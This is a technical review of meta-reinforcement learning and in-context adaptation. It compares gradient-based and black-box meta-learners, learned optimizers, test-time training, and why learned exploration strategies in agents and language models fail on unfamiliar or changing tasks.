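MetaBFM did about as well as a conventional meta-trained agent on the 45 training skills, but it too failed on the five new ones. Grigsby and colleagues then tested it on an easier kind of new task. In all 50 environments, they replaced the usual reward with one for moving the gripper to a hidden spot that the agent had come near while exploring. MetaBFM improved steadily when it searched for a behaviour to fit the new reward, but stayed near chance when it acted as a conventional meta-trained agent would. It could pursue a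 new goal by searching among its behaviours, provided the goal required only what it had already practised.

Another experiment changed only the reward and the details of the body. The researchers trained agents on 10,000 randomly varied two-legged walkers, always rewarding them for walking forwards. On new bodies, the conventional agent still walked well and handled the closely related rewards for standing and running. It did not adapt to rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, while MetaBFM kept improving on all three.

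The conventional agent probably failed because every training task had the same reward function, so it never needed to work out from its rewards what to do. It had learned to adapt to a new body, which was the only thing that varied across the training tasks.

### More training or more variety?

In another experiment, Grigsby and colleagues used a simpler world, a grid whose layout and rewards could both change. A conventional agent did better on new tasks when training included more layouts or more reward functions, but it needed many of both to do about as well on new tasks as on the ones it had trained on. Training on many tasks is therefore not enough to close this gap if the tasks all vary in the same respect.

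More computation did not reliably make up for missing variety either. As Yan and colleagues increased training computation in the grid game, accuracy on unseen pairs rose and then levelled off near 70%. The planner's gain from context peaked at 45.9 percentage points and fell to 26.6 with the most computation. Late in six additional training runs, prediction error on familiar rules fell every time, but error on unseen pairs rose in five. Similarly, the transformer trained on the toy language first found a general rule and then specialised in its training topics. Prediction did not decline this way in the game with keys and doors, where training included combinations.

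The *Vintix II* agent did much better on Meta-World's held-out skills than its predecessor, but it had more data and a different training method, so scale alone may not explain the improvement. It was trained on less than one token per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 recommended in research on language models, so a larger dataset might change its results considerably.

None of these experiments tests a truly foreign domain. The *Vintix II* network has separate input and output layers for each format of observations and actions, so it cannot attempt a task with a new format. One of the held-out two-handed tasks had a new format, and the researchers gave it a score of zero. The world models received steps recorded from random actions, so the experiments don't show whether an agent choosing its own actions would have gathered equally useful evidence. LaMer's base model is far smaller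 than the leading language models of late 2026. Those models may need fewer attempts to work out an unfamiliar task, but their training data would make it even harder to establish that the task was unfamiliar.

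## Do gradient-based meta-learners adapt further than black-box ones?

Experiments mostly show that gradient-based meta-learners such as MAML adapt further than black-box learners with fixed weights. A learner with fixed weights can adapt only in the ways it learned during meta-training, so more experience on a new task may not help. A gradient-based learner can keep updating its weights as long as the task provides a training signal. But a black-box learner can also gain this advantage if its weights are trained on the new task, and such training can take a lot of data.

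### What consistency promises

A learner is consistent if it reaches the right solution on any task, given enough data. For a learner $f$ that sees data $\mathcal{D}$ from a task and must predict the output $y^*$ for an input $x^*$, Xiong and colleagues write this as

$$\lim_{|\mathcal{D}|\to\infty} f(\mathcal{D},x^*) = y^* \quad \text{for all } x^*, y^* \text{ in the task.}$$

Learning the slope $w^*$ of a straight line through the origin shows why gradient descent can have this property. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at a guess $w$ is simply $w-w^*$. After $t$ steps of size $\alpha$ from a starting guess $w_0$,

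$$w_t - w^* = (1-\alpha)^t\,(w_0-w^*).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, five steps leave 59% of the original distance to the true slope and 50 steps leave 0.5%, whether that slope is 0.5 or 500. Meta-training can pick a starting guess close to the slopes it has seen, but the steps still converge to the true slope when it is not one of them.

A fixed network has no such rule built in. For example, the transformers in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* lose accuracy on larger outputs. After training on straight lines with slopes and intercepts between −1 and 1, they have a mean squared error of 0.000009 on that range, 0.04 on a range twice as wide and 27 on one ten times as wide. Always answering zero would give an error of about 44 on the widest range.

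The paper also proves that a standard transformer's predictions can't exceed a fixed size, because its last layer rescales the internal values before reading out an answer. Such a network can't be consistent for lines that run beyond that size, however many examples it is given. Rescaling is only part of the problem, because a transformer trained without it had no such limit and its error still grew sharply.

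RL²'s network may fail to encode unfamiliar experience in its hidden state, and its fixed weights may map the resulting hidden state to poor actions.

The guarantee for gradient descent is also weaker than the example suggests. When fitting a straight line, the loss has a single lowest point, but a deep network's loss can have many dips where descent gets stuck. Researchers call gradient descent consistent mainly because it usually works in practice. Reinforcement learning meets the assumptions even less well, because data are limited and depend on the agent's own actions. Xiong and colleagues accept that deep reinforcement learning is typically not consistent in theory, so they set out to measure "practical consistency", meaning how well an agent adapts with a large but limited amount of experience.

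### An early comparison

MAML's adaptation rule is fixed in advance, but this need not restrict what it can learn. Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that, with the right starting weights, a deep enough network can approximate any continuous learning procedure in a single gradient step, provided the procedure ignores the order of the examples.

Depth matters because one example can change each weight matrix only by a rank-one matrix, so the proof combines the changes from many layers. The correct answer must also be recoverable from the gradient of the loss. This holds for squared error and cross-entropy but not for absolute error, whose gradient shows the direction of a mistake but not its size.

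This result gives no reason to expect gradient descent to do better on unfamiliar tasks. If one gradient step can reproduce any learning procedure, it can also reproduce a narrow one that works only on the training tasks. Any advantage would have to come from the procedure that meta-training finds, or from taking more steps.

Finn and Levine therefore ran experiments comparing MAML with SNAIL and MetaNet, two leading meta-learners of the time that learn their own way of using examples. In one test, the learners had to reconstruct a sine wave from five points. The training waves had amplitudes between 0.1 and 5 and phases between 0 and π, and the test extended the upper limits to 10 and 2π. In another, the researchers slanted or resized handwritten characters, and the learners had to recognise them from one example of each. All three learners did about equally well on familiar tasks, but MAML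 did better on the altered ones.

MAML also benefited from more gradient steps than it had taken in meta-training. On sine waves, it kept improving after the usual five steps, especially on unfamiliar waves. In character recognition, it took 100 steps on 20 examples without losing test accuracy, whereas a network with random starting weights overfitted badly. These networks were small by today's standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about current transformers.

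### New goals, speeds and bodies

Xiong and colleagues ran a broader test with MAML, RL² and VariBAD. VariBAD is another black-box agent. One of its networks learns to predict the task's rewards and dynamics, and passes its current estimate of the task to a separate policy. The test had five groups of tasks: the circle with goals in a new quarter, the same circle with a reward only near the goal, the half cheetah at a new range of speeds, a switch from target speeds to running in a given direction, and a swap between the cheetah's body and the ant's. The speed tasks used six ranges between −3 and 3, where negative speeds mean running backwards.

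Their consistency score compares the meta-trained agent with one that learns the test task from scratch. If $R$ is the total reward in an episode, the score is

$$c_{\text{score}}=\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the adapted agent does only as well as a network with random weights, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the agent trained from scratch. A negative score means it does worse than the random network. The table gives averages over all the out-of-distribution pairs in each group. "Continued" means the researchers kept training all of the black-box agent's weights on the test task.

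| Agent | Circle | Cheetah speed | Speed to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², continued | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, continued | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, the black-box agents were little better than untrained networks, and on the circle they were worse. An agent that stays near the centre is always about one radius from the goal, while one that has learned to go right can end up almost two radii from a goal on the left.

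MAML came close to the agents trained from scratch in all four of these groups. It scored 0.00 when rewards appeared only near the goal, because it never found a reward.

The scores cannot show that MAML learns *faster*, because the agents had very different amounts of experience. RL² and VariBAD with fixed weights adapted over a few episodes. MAML and the agents with continued training had 2 million time steps on each circle or speed task (20,000 walks or 10,000 runs), 5 million for the change from speed to direction, and 10 million for a new body. Each score is also the best point on a smoothed learning curve, so it measures how good an agent can become with ample data. The ranking could be very different if agents had only ten episodes to adapt.

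Even MAML's 0.99 means only that, after 10,000 runs, the agent was about as good as one that had never been meta-trained. Meta-training would still be worthwhile if it got the agent to that level sooner.

### When meta-training slows learning down

Xiong and colleagues measured speed by dividing the number of steps an agent trained from scratch took to reach its peak performance by the number the meta-trained agent took to reach its own. A ratio above 1 means meta-training sped up learning, and a ratio below 1 means it slowed learning, which is called negative transfer. The comparison is only fair if both agents reach a similar peak, because a meta-trained agent that quickly plateaus at a poor solution also gets a high ratio.

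On the circle, RL² and VariBAD with continued training showed negative transfer for most pairs of quarters. MAML was faster than training from scratch for some pairs and slower for others. Performance was generally worse when the goal was in the opposite quarter than in a neighbouring one.

In the cheetah results, an untrained agent can be treated as if it started at a speed of zero. Meta-training tended to save time if the midpoint of the training speeds was closer to the midpoint of the test speeds than zero was. For test speeds from 2 to 3, an agent trained on speeds from 0 to 1 is 2 units away and an untrained one is 2.5 units away, so meta-training should help. An agent trained on speeds from −1 to 0 is 3 units away and would probably have done better without meta-training.

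Similarity isn't always this easy to judge. Agents trained to run at a set speed in one direction adapted well to running as far as possible in the other, perhaps because they had already learned how to run fast. Training on the ant also helped with the cheetah much more than the reverse. The ant has more sensors and joints, and an agent trained on the cheetah has never used the extra ones.

### Continued training for black-box agents

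Judging by the table, updating the weights on the new task seems to matter more than the choice of meta-learner. With continued training, VariBAD matched or beat MAML in three of the four groups, but did much worse than MAML on changes of body. Continued training improved RL² in all four groups, but it still did worse than MAML.

Xiong and colleagues also continued *meta-training* the agents on many tasks from the new distribution, then tested them on further tasks from it. Here a score of 1 means the agent did as well as one meta-trained from scratch on the new distribution. VariBAD scored between 0.99 and 1.06 in the first three groups in the table and 0.66 on changes of body. MAML scored between 0.59 and 0.80 in all four groups. Someone who expects many new tasks, such as driving in the cities of a new country, may therefore do better by continuing to meta-train a black-box agent.

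Continued training sometimes caused VariBAD's performance to dip when the test task came from the training distribution, so the designer must decide when to start updating the weights.

Adaptation can require far less new data. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) introduces MIER, an agent built around a model that predicts the next state and reward. The model and a separate policy both receive a context of five numbers that describes the current task. On a new task, MIER updates the context with gradient steps until the model's predictions fit the data.

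That alone does not make the agent consistent, because an unfamiliar task may produce a context that the policy was not trained on. MIER therefore takes the starting states of recorded steps from the training tasks, picks new actions and uses the adapted model to predict what would have happened in the new task. It then improves the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on these relabelled steps.

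Each new task supplied only 200 or 400 time steps of data, or one or two episodes. In one test, the half cheetah trained at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second and had to run at 2.5 to 3. In another, the ant trained on directions covering three quarters of a circle and had to run in directions from the remaining quarter. MIER beat both MAML and PEARL, a black-box agent, in these tests. It also did better when the researchers reversed the controls of a joint that had always worked normally in training. MIER needed relabelling to beat PEARL in the hardest of these tests, the ant with reversed joints.

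Not all of these results test consistency, however. For the ant's directions and for both robots with reversed joints, Mendonca and colleagues took gradient steps only on the context, not on the model's weights. The context's five numbers cannot describe every possible task, so the model was not strictly consistent in those tests. MIER also needs its old data, and the new task must have the same kinds of states and actions as the old ones.

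MAML needs more data partly because it relies on policy gradients, which require fresh experience. Methods that estimate the long-term value of each action need less data, but each update carries information back by only one time step. A 200-step episode would therefore need at least 200 updates, but MAML's inner loop takes only a few. Mendonca and colleagues tried to combine MAML with such methods and could not get it to work even on their easiest task.

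### Learned optimizers

A learned optimizer falls between the two designs. Like MAML, it changes the weights of the network that solves the task, but a second, smaller network computes those changes from the gradients. Because this update rule is learned during meta-training, access to gradients no longer guarantees progress.

The best-known example is VeLO, which took about 4,000 months of computing time on Google's TPU chips to meta-train. According to *VeLO* (2022), it beat standard optimizers with tuned learning rates on all 83 tasks in its main benchmark, without any tuning itself. It also did well on several kinds of network not seen in meta-training, including ones that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs.

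VeLO failed mostly on large networks and long training runs. It fell behind on networks with more than about 500 million parameters, and few of its training tasks had used networks even 5% of that size. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step.

VeLO's longest meta-training runs lasted 200,000 steps. On a task predicting crystal properties, it was far better than a tuned standard optimizer for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than both that optimizer and its own shorter runs. It also had trouble resuming training after a completed run, since it had always started from random weights in meta-training. In one reinforcement-learning test, an ant agent trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

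A later evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), found that VeLO was not consistently better than standard optimizers and that its results often depended heavily on the planned number of steps the user gave it. Learned optimizers can also diverge on long runs, even on familiar problems. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022), one did so after very fast early progress, while a version that could switch to plain gradient descent kept converging.

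Newer learned optimizers generalize much further, partly because they learn less of the update rule. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) let the user set the size of each step and meta-trained only the rest of the rule. They also rescaled the network's outputs to prevent huge updates on unfamiliar problems. Meta-training used four small image-classification tasks and took 4.5 hours on a graphics processor.

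The resulting rule trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in meta-training, and was competitive with AdamW, a standard optimizer. It also stayed stable for 50,000 steps on image classification, 25 times longer than any run in meta-training. The comparison with VeLO is a little uneven, because Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for their optimizer on each task, while VeLO set its own step sizes. Their design deliberately leaves the learning rate to the user because step sizes set by a network had generalized poorly.

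In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) kept existing optimizer designs and changed the meta-training. They often restarted practice runs from a late point in an earlier run, so the optimizer saw more of the situations in which long runs fail. They also had it imitate a standard optimizer early in meta-training. All the practice networks had a single layer of 32 units.

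Huang and colleagues then used the optimizers to train a large image classifier. A simple learned optimizer reached 32.1% accuracy with ordinary meta-training and 75.2% with the new method, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. The best version, built on Celo2, reached 76.4%. On the 1.3-billion-parameter language model, however, the standard optimizer Muon still did best. They report that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

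### Training a transformer on its prompt

Language models can also adapt by test-time training, in which a model takes gradient steps on the current task's examples before it answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) tests this on 27 difficult reasoning tasks with ten examples each. For each task, the method trains a small set of additional weights on practice prompts that include some of the examples and use another as the question. Accuracy rose from 50.5% with in-context learning alone to 57.8%. Both methods used the same ten examples, so the gradient steps needed no extra data.

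But pretrained weights can also get in the way. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, worked out the effect of one gradient step on linear attention, the simplified transformer layer. The model predicts a linear function with $d$ coefficients from $n$ examples in its prompt, after a gradient step on $k$ further examples. If pretraining covered all directions equally, starting from the pretrained weights is better than starting from zero only when

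$$\frac{k}{d} \;<\; \frac{(n/d+1)^2}{n/d+2}.$$

With 400 coefficients and 200 examples in the prompt, the threshold is about 360 further examples. The pretrained model's error starts at about 67% of that of a model that always answers zero, and one step can reduce it to 37% at best, however many examples the step uses. With zero weights, the error starts at 100%, but one step can reduce it to about 3%. This is because a single step can fit one new task when the weights start at zero but changes them too little to undo the effects of pretraining.

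The threshold depends on how well pretraining matches the new task. If the task lies entirely in directions that pretraining didn't cover, starting from zero is always better than starting from the pretrained weights. If pretraining covered only the direction of the new task, the pretrained weights are always better in the limit of large problems.

Gozeten and colleagues saw the same crossover in a transformer with GPT-2's architecture after swapping the strongly and weakly varying directions. Pretraining helped when there were few new examples, but training from scratch worked better when there were many. This is the negative transfer Xiong and colleagues found in agents.

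They also tried test-time training on TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Afterwards it did almost as well with 200 examples in its prompt as it had with 1,000. The weight updates used 1,000 examples, though, so the method shortened the prompt but didn't reduce the amount of data to collect.

Gradient steps do not always generalize better than reading the same information in a prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), pretrained models draw conclusions from invented facts that they receive either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. With the same data, in-context learning could generalize more flexibly overall. Fine-tuning improved when the training data also included conclusions that the model had drawn in context. A learner can be good at this kind of inference from new facts and still be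 poor at overriding an old habit, which the earlier test with swapped meanings of "yes" and "no" required. Fine-tuning did much better than prompting on that test.

The two forms of adaptation can also interfere with each other. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, for linear attention, fine-tuning all the weights to answer without examples can damage the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Updating only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, avoids this damage. Also training the model to answer with examples during fine-tuning improves performance on the target task but may make the model worse at learning unfamiliar tasks. RL² resets its hidden state before each new task, but changes to the weights remain unless someone restores the old weights.

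## Why do learned exploration strategies persist where they no longer fit?

An agent learns only from the places it visits and the actions it tries. Meta-training rewards it for finding the training goals quickly, so it learns to search only where those goals were. If the reward in a new task is somewhere else, the agent finds nothing and gets no information about where else to look. It then searches the same area again, and may never collect the evidence that its strategy is wrong.

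### No reward, no gradient

Gradient steps do not always break this loop. In the sparse version of the circle test, where the reward was zero until the agent came close to the goal, MAML had a consistency score of 0.00, even though Xiong and colleagues gave it 5 million time steps, or 50,000 walks, on each new task.

The cause is the way MAML's inner loop estimates its gradient. In the simplest form, after $N$ walks with total rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$, the estimate is

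$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

Adaptation makes the actions in each walk more likely in proportion to the reward that walk earned. If every reward is zero, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Xiong and colleagues found that MAML's gradients stayed at zero throughout adaptation because the agent explored only a small area on the side where its training goals had been, so its last walk used the same weights as its first.

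An agent trained from scratch also gets no guidance toward the goal in the sparse version, but it isn't biased toward a particular direction, so it presumably has a better chance of finding the goal by accident.

The black-box agents did slightly better, mostly because continued training disturbed their behaviour, not because they searched well. With continued training, VariBAD scored 0.29 on average and RL² scored 0.42. Xiong and colleagues plotted the paths of a VariBAD agent that had trained on goals to the left and now had to go right. With fixed weights, it followed the same path to the left every time. Once its weights could change, it began to wander and sometimes ended up on the right. Some parts of VariBAD, such as the network that predicts what will happen next, learn even when all rewards are zero. Changes in those parts disturbed the agent's behaviour enough to make it try new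 directions. These disturbances are more or less random, so nothing guarantees that they will lead to the goal.

### A slightly wider range of goals

A learned exploration strategy can fail even after a small shift in where the goals are. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of a robot that has to find a hidden target. On its training tasks, the robot explores efficiently and soon learns to walk to the target. When the targets come from a slightly wider range, its exploration fails catastrophically and it adapts poorly.

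In their experiments, simulated robots trained on goals up to 0.5 units from the start, then faced goals up to 0.7 units away. They earned a reward only close to the goal and had two episodes per task. RL², VariBAD and HyperX, an agent designed for difficult exploration, all got worse as the goals moved outwards, even after fine-tuning on 250 tasks from the new range. (The shift is larger than it sounds. A disc with a radius of 0.7 has almost twice the area of one with a radius of 0.5.)

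Ajay and colleagues also analysed a simplified search problem in which an agent must end an episode exactly at a hidden goal. The agent explores in the same random way in every episode until it succeeds, then returns to the goal in every later episode. If its exploration ends at place $g$ with probability $d(g)$, it needs $1/d(g)$ episodes on average to find a goal there. When goals appear at $g$ with probability $p(g)$ in training, the search that is fastest on average has $d(g)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(g)}$.

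Suppose there are 100 places, and training puts the goal in one half of them except for a small fraction $\beta$ of tasks. The best search for each $\beta$ then takes this long:

| Share of training goals in the rare half | Episodes to find a goal in the common half | Episodes to find a goal in the rare half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 55 | 548 |
| 0.01% | 50.5 | 5,050 |
| 0 | 50 | Never |

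Specialising can at best halve the search time, from 100 episodes to 50, but it can lengthen the search for a rare goal without limit. Rarity also matters far more here than in prediction, where making a task 100 times rarer adds only about 7 bits to the upper bound on a Bayesian predictor's total extra loss. In this example, the same change makes the search about nine times longer.

### How good rewards can trap an agent

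Finding some reward does not necessarily help. Consider an agent trained on two arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, without being told which is which. A success on an arm multiplies the odds that it is the good one by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a failure divides them by 9. A failure on one arm therefore has the same effect on the odds as a success on the other.

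The agent therefore needs only a running count of successes minus failures, with the sign reversed for pulls of the second arm. Its best policy is to play the first arm when the count is positive, the second when it is negative, and either when it is zero. Both arms are equally informative, so the agent never has to pull one just to learn something. In training, this policy plays the bad arm only 0.78 times on average, for a total regret of 0.625 however long the task lasts.

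Now suppose the agent faces two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8. A positive count favours the worse arm, and the agent also plays that arm at the start and whenever the count is zero. While the agent plays the worse arm, the count rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4. Once the count is negative, the agent plays the better arm, and the count falls with probability 0.8 and rises with probability 0.2.

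The count is a random walk that tends to move away from the point at which the agent would switch. Let $p>1/2$ be the chance that a step moves away from that point, and $r$ the chance that the walk ever gets one step closer to it than it is now. The walk either gets closer at once or moves away and then has two steps to make up, so

$$r=(1-p)+p\,r^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

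The agent thus leaves the worse arm with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and stays for good with probability 1/3. After it has left, it comes back with probability 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and is then where it started. The probability $w$ that it ends up on the worse arm for good satisfies

$$w=\frac13+\frac23\cdot\frac14\,w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=0.4.$$

In 40% of runs, the agent settles permanently on the worse arm and loses 0.2 per pull. Averaged over all runs, regret grows indefinitely by 0.08 per pull, reaching about 81 after 1,000 pulls. If the agent had started on the better arm and returned there on ties, it would still have settled on the worse one in 10% of runs.

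A trapped agent is also extremely confident that it has found the better arm. After 100 further pulls of the worse arm, its count has risen by about 20, which multiplies the odds that this is the 0.9 arm by roughly 10¹⁹. The prior allows only payout rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and an arm that pays 60% of the time fits 0.9 far better than 0.1. If the agent were pulling the better arm instead, it would become just as sure that that one was the 0.9 arm. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto describe this situation, in which the supported task closest to the truth depends on what the agent is doing.

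The agent can get stuck on the worse arm only if that arm gives a reward more than half the time. When the arms' reward probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, the agent always settles on the better one. When they are 0.2 and 0.4, it settles on neither and keeps switching between them indefinitely, spending a quarter of its pulls on the worse arm. The agent learned in training what counts as a good reward rate, and it stops exploring when an arm seems to meet that standard.

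### Language models trained on bandits

Real systems show a weaker version of this pattern. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen 2.5 language models (3 and 7 billion parameters) on five-armed bandit problems. At each step the model saw how often it had pulled each arm and the average reward, reasoned in writing, and chose an arm. Each training problem lasted 50 steps, and each of the 64 new test problems lasted 300.

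The study compared four kinds of training. Two used reinforcement learning on the model's own results, with either the actual rewards or a less noisy score based on regret. The other two taught the model to imitate UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest total. One rewarded the model for making the same choice as UCB, and the other fine-tuned it on worked UCB calculations.

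The table shows the results for the larger model on problems like those in training. The last column gives the share of problems in which the player never pulled the best arm from step 50 onward.

| Player | Average reward | Pulls of the best arm | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained on actual rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| Trained on regret-based score | 1.01 | 81.1% | 3.1% |
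| Fine-tuned on UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Always the best average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Every kind of training raised the average reward but also introduced runs in which the model stopped pulling the best arm. The highest rate, 7.8%, is five problems out of 64, compared with two for UCB and none for the untrained model, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Training also changed the model's share of best-arm pulls, which had clustered around a middle value, so that it tended to pull the best arm either nearly always or hardly ever.

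The model that learned to match UCB shows how this happens. UCB scores arm $a$ at step $t$ with the formula on the left, where $Q_t(a)$ is the arm's average reward, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has pulled it, and $C$ is a constant. In 98% of its written reasoning, the model used the formula on the right instead:

$$Q_t(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}\qquad\qquad Q_t(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log (N_t(a)+1)}{N_t(a)}}$$

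In the left-hand formula, the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing with $t$, so UCB eventually returns to every arm. In the learned formula, an arm's bonus depends only on its own pulls, so it stops changing when the model stops pulling that arm.

Suppose the best arm gave a reward of −0.1 on its only pull, through bad luck, while another arm averages a steady 1.0. With $C=0.5$, the value Chen and colleagues used for UCB, UCB would try the best arm again at about step 250. With the learned formula, the best arm's bonus stays at 0.83 even if $C=1$. Its reward plus bonus is then 0.73, so the model never pulls it again unless the other arm's average drops.

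Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the model learned this formula. Late in a problem, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the best average, so rewarding the model for agreeing with UCB mostly rewards it for being greedy. The model also wrote down the correct formula early in training but often miscalculated it, so training may have penalised the formula for errors in arithmetic. The training length probably matters too, because on a 50-step problem, a model that stops trying an arm at step 40 can lose at most ten steps of reward.

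Training did not have this effect on every model. The 3-billion-parameter version was already greedy before training and abandoned the best arm in 12.5% of problems. Reinforcement learning on the regret-based score reduced that rate to zero, while rewarding the model for matching UCB raised it to 14.1%.

The habits transferred better to some new kinds of bandit than to others. Some models were trained on rewards drawn from a bell curve, which can be negative, and others on rewards of 0 or 1. Most did reasonably well on the kind of reward they hadn't been trained on, and they also coped with ten arms instead of five. They did poorly when rewards became noisier but the differences between the arms' average rewards didn't grow, because committing quickly to an arm is riskier when the observed averages are unreliable.

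One failure came from arithmetic rather than exploration. The model was fine-tuned on UCB calculations with rewards of 0 or 1, which included no negative numbers. On one set of problems with negative rewards, it got sums wrong, and in 78% of its choices it did not pick the arm it had just scored highest. Lowering all rewards by 1 increased this share to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. High regret on an unfamiliar bandit can therefore come from bad arithmetic as well as from a greedy strategy carried out correctly.

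### Greediness without bandit training

Language models can stop exploring early even without training on bandits. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 pulls on bandits with ten arms. The 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the arms on average, and the 9- and 27-billion versions tried 65%. The models rarely tried a new arm after the first ten pulls. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45% of them.

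The smallest model also had a cruder habit of repeating frequent actions. When the researchers filled its history with repetitions of one action, it chose that action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time and favoured the action with the highest average reward. Schmied and colleagues also found that the models often reasoned correctly about what to do but then took the greedy action.

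Reinforcement learning made the Gemma models explore more, though still not enough, but it made the larger Qwen model in Chen and colleagues' experiments explore less. These results are compatible if training moves models towards whatever earns the most within the training episodes, since the Gemma models were initially too greedy and the larger Qwen model initially explored a lot. The training objective matters too. Jiang and colleagues report that their LaMer method, which rewards a model for success across several attempts, produces more varied behaviour than ordinary reinforcement learning.

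Expectations from pretraining can narrow a model's search before it tries any arm. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) varied the names of the arms and found that informative names made models explore less, which helped when the names matched the rewards and badly hurt performance when they did not. Negative rewards also prompted much more exploration than equivalent positive ones. A model whose pretraining text mostly described positive rewards may treat a negative one as a sign that something better is available, much as the agent trained on reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 abandons any arm that gives a reward less than half the time.

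Simple instructions can improve exploration. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested older models such as GPT-4. The models often committed early to a worse arm when told only to maximise reward, but explored better when told to find out which arm was best. In a five-by-five grid with a hidden reward, however, they kept returning to squares they had already searched, and more detailed instructions only partly fixed this.

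### When the task changes midway

So far each task has stayed the same throughout. If the task changes, evidence that was once correct can mislead the agent. Suppose the agent trained on 0.9 and 0.1 has played the good arm 100 times, which brings its count to about 80, and then the arms swap probabilities. Each pull of the same arm now lowers the count by 0.8 on average, so the agent needs about 100 more pulls before it tries the other arm. If the swap came after 1,000 pulls, it would need about 1,000 more.

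This slowness comes from the task prior, which contains no tasks that change. If the arms had swapped with a probability of 1% at every step during training, an ideal learner could never be more than 99% sure which arm would be better on the next pull, and two failures in a row would be enough to make it switch. A network from Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues did adjust its pace in this way, but they had trained it on drifting and jumping odds.

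Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey this problem for agents with fixed weights. They describe context as having a lifetime. It helps while it identifies the current conditions, hurts once it ties the agent to past conditions, and becomes useful again if those conditions return. An agent that forgets all old context would therefore lose information it may need later. Run and Ding point out that the usual tests present new but unchanging tasks, so they cannot show whether an agent can discard stale evidence. They recommend measuring how quickly the agent recovers after a change.

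*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In the test, one arm rewarded 80% of pulls and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 pulls. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the arm that had been better, and in some runs it kept choosing that arm every time. This happened even though its training data included a similar task with several reversals.

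In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) separates perseverative errors, in which a player sticks to a rule that no longer works, from other mistakes. All the language models except DeepSeek made more perseverative errors, while people made more of the other mistakes.

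Language models can also switch almost instantly. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a task in which the correct responses reverse without warning. In some sessions, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after the reversal and recovered on the next, even for items the model had not yet seen under the new rule. In others, it recovered slowly, item by item. The researchers sorted sessions by accuracy on that next trial, so the fast group is fast partly by definition, but these sessions still show that a single error can be enough. This makes sense if the feedback is reliable, because one error then rules out the old rule, whereas in a bandit that gives a reward 80% of the time, one failure is only weak evidence of a change.

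### How many failures should it take?

Persistence is often the right response to failure. In a puzzle world built by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer always does. After $k$ failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

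$$\pi(k)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2^k},$$

or 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the agent has one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$. The hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds 0.44, so an ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches.

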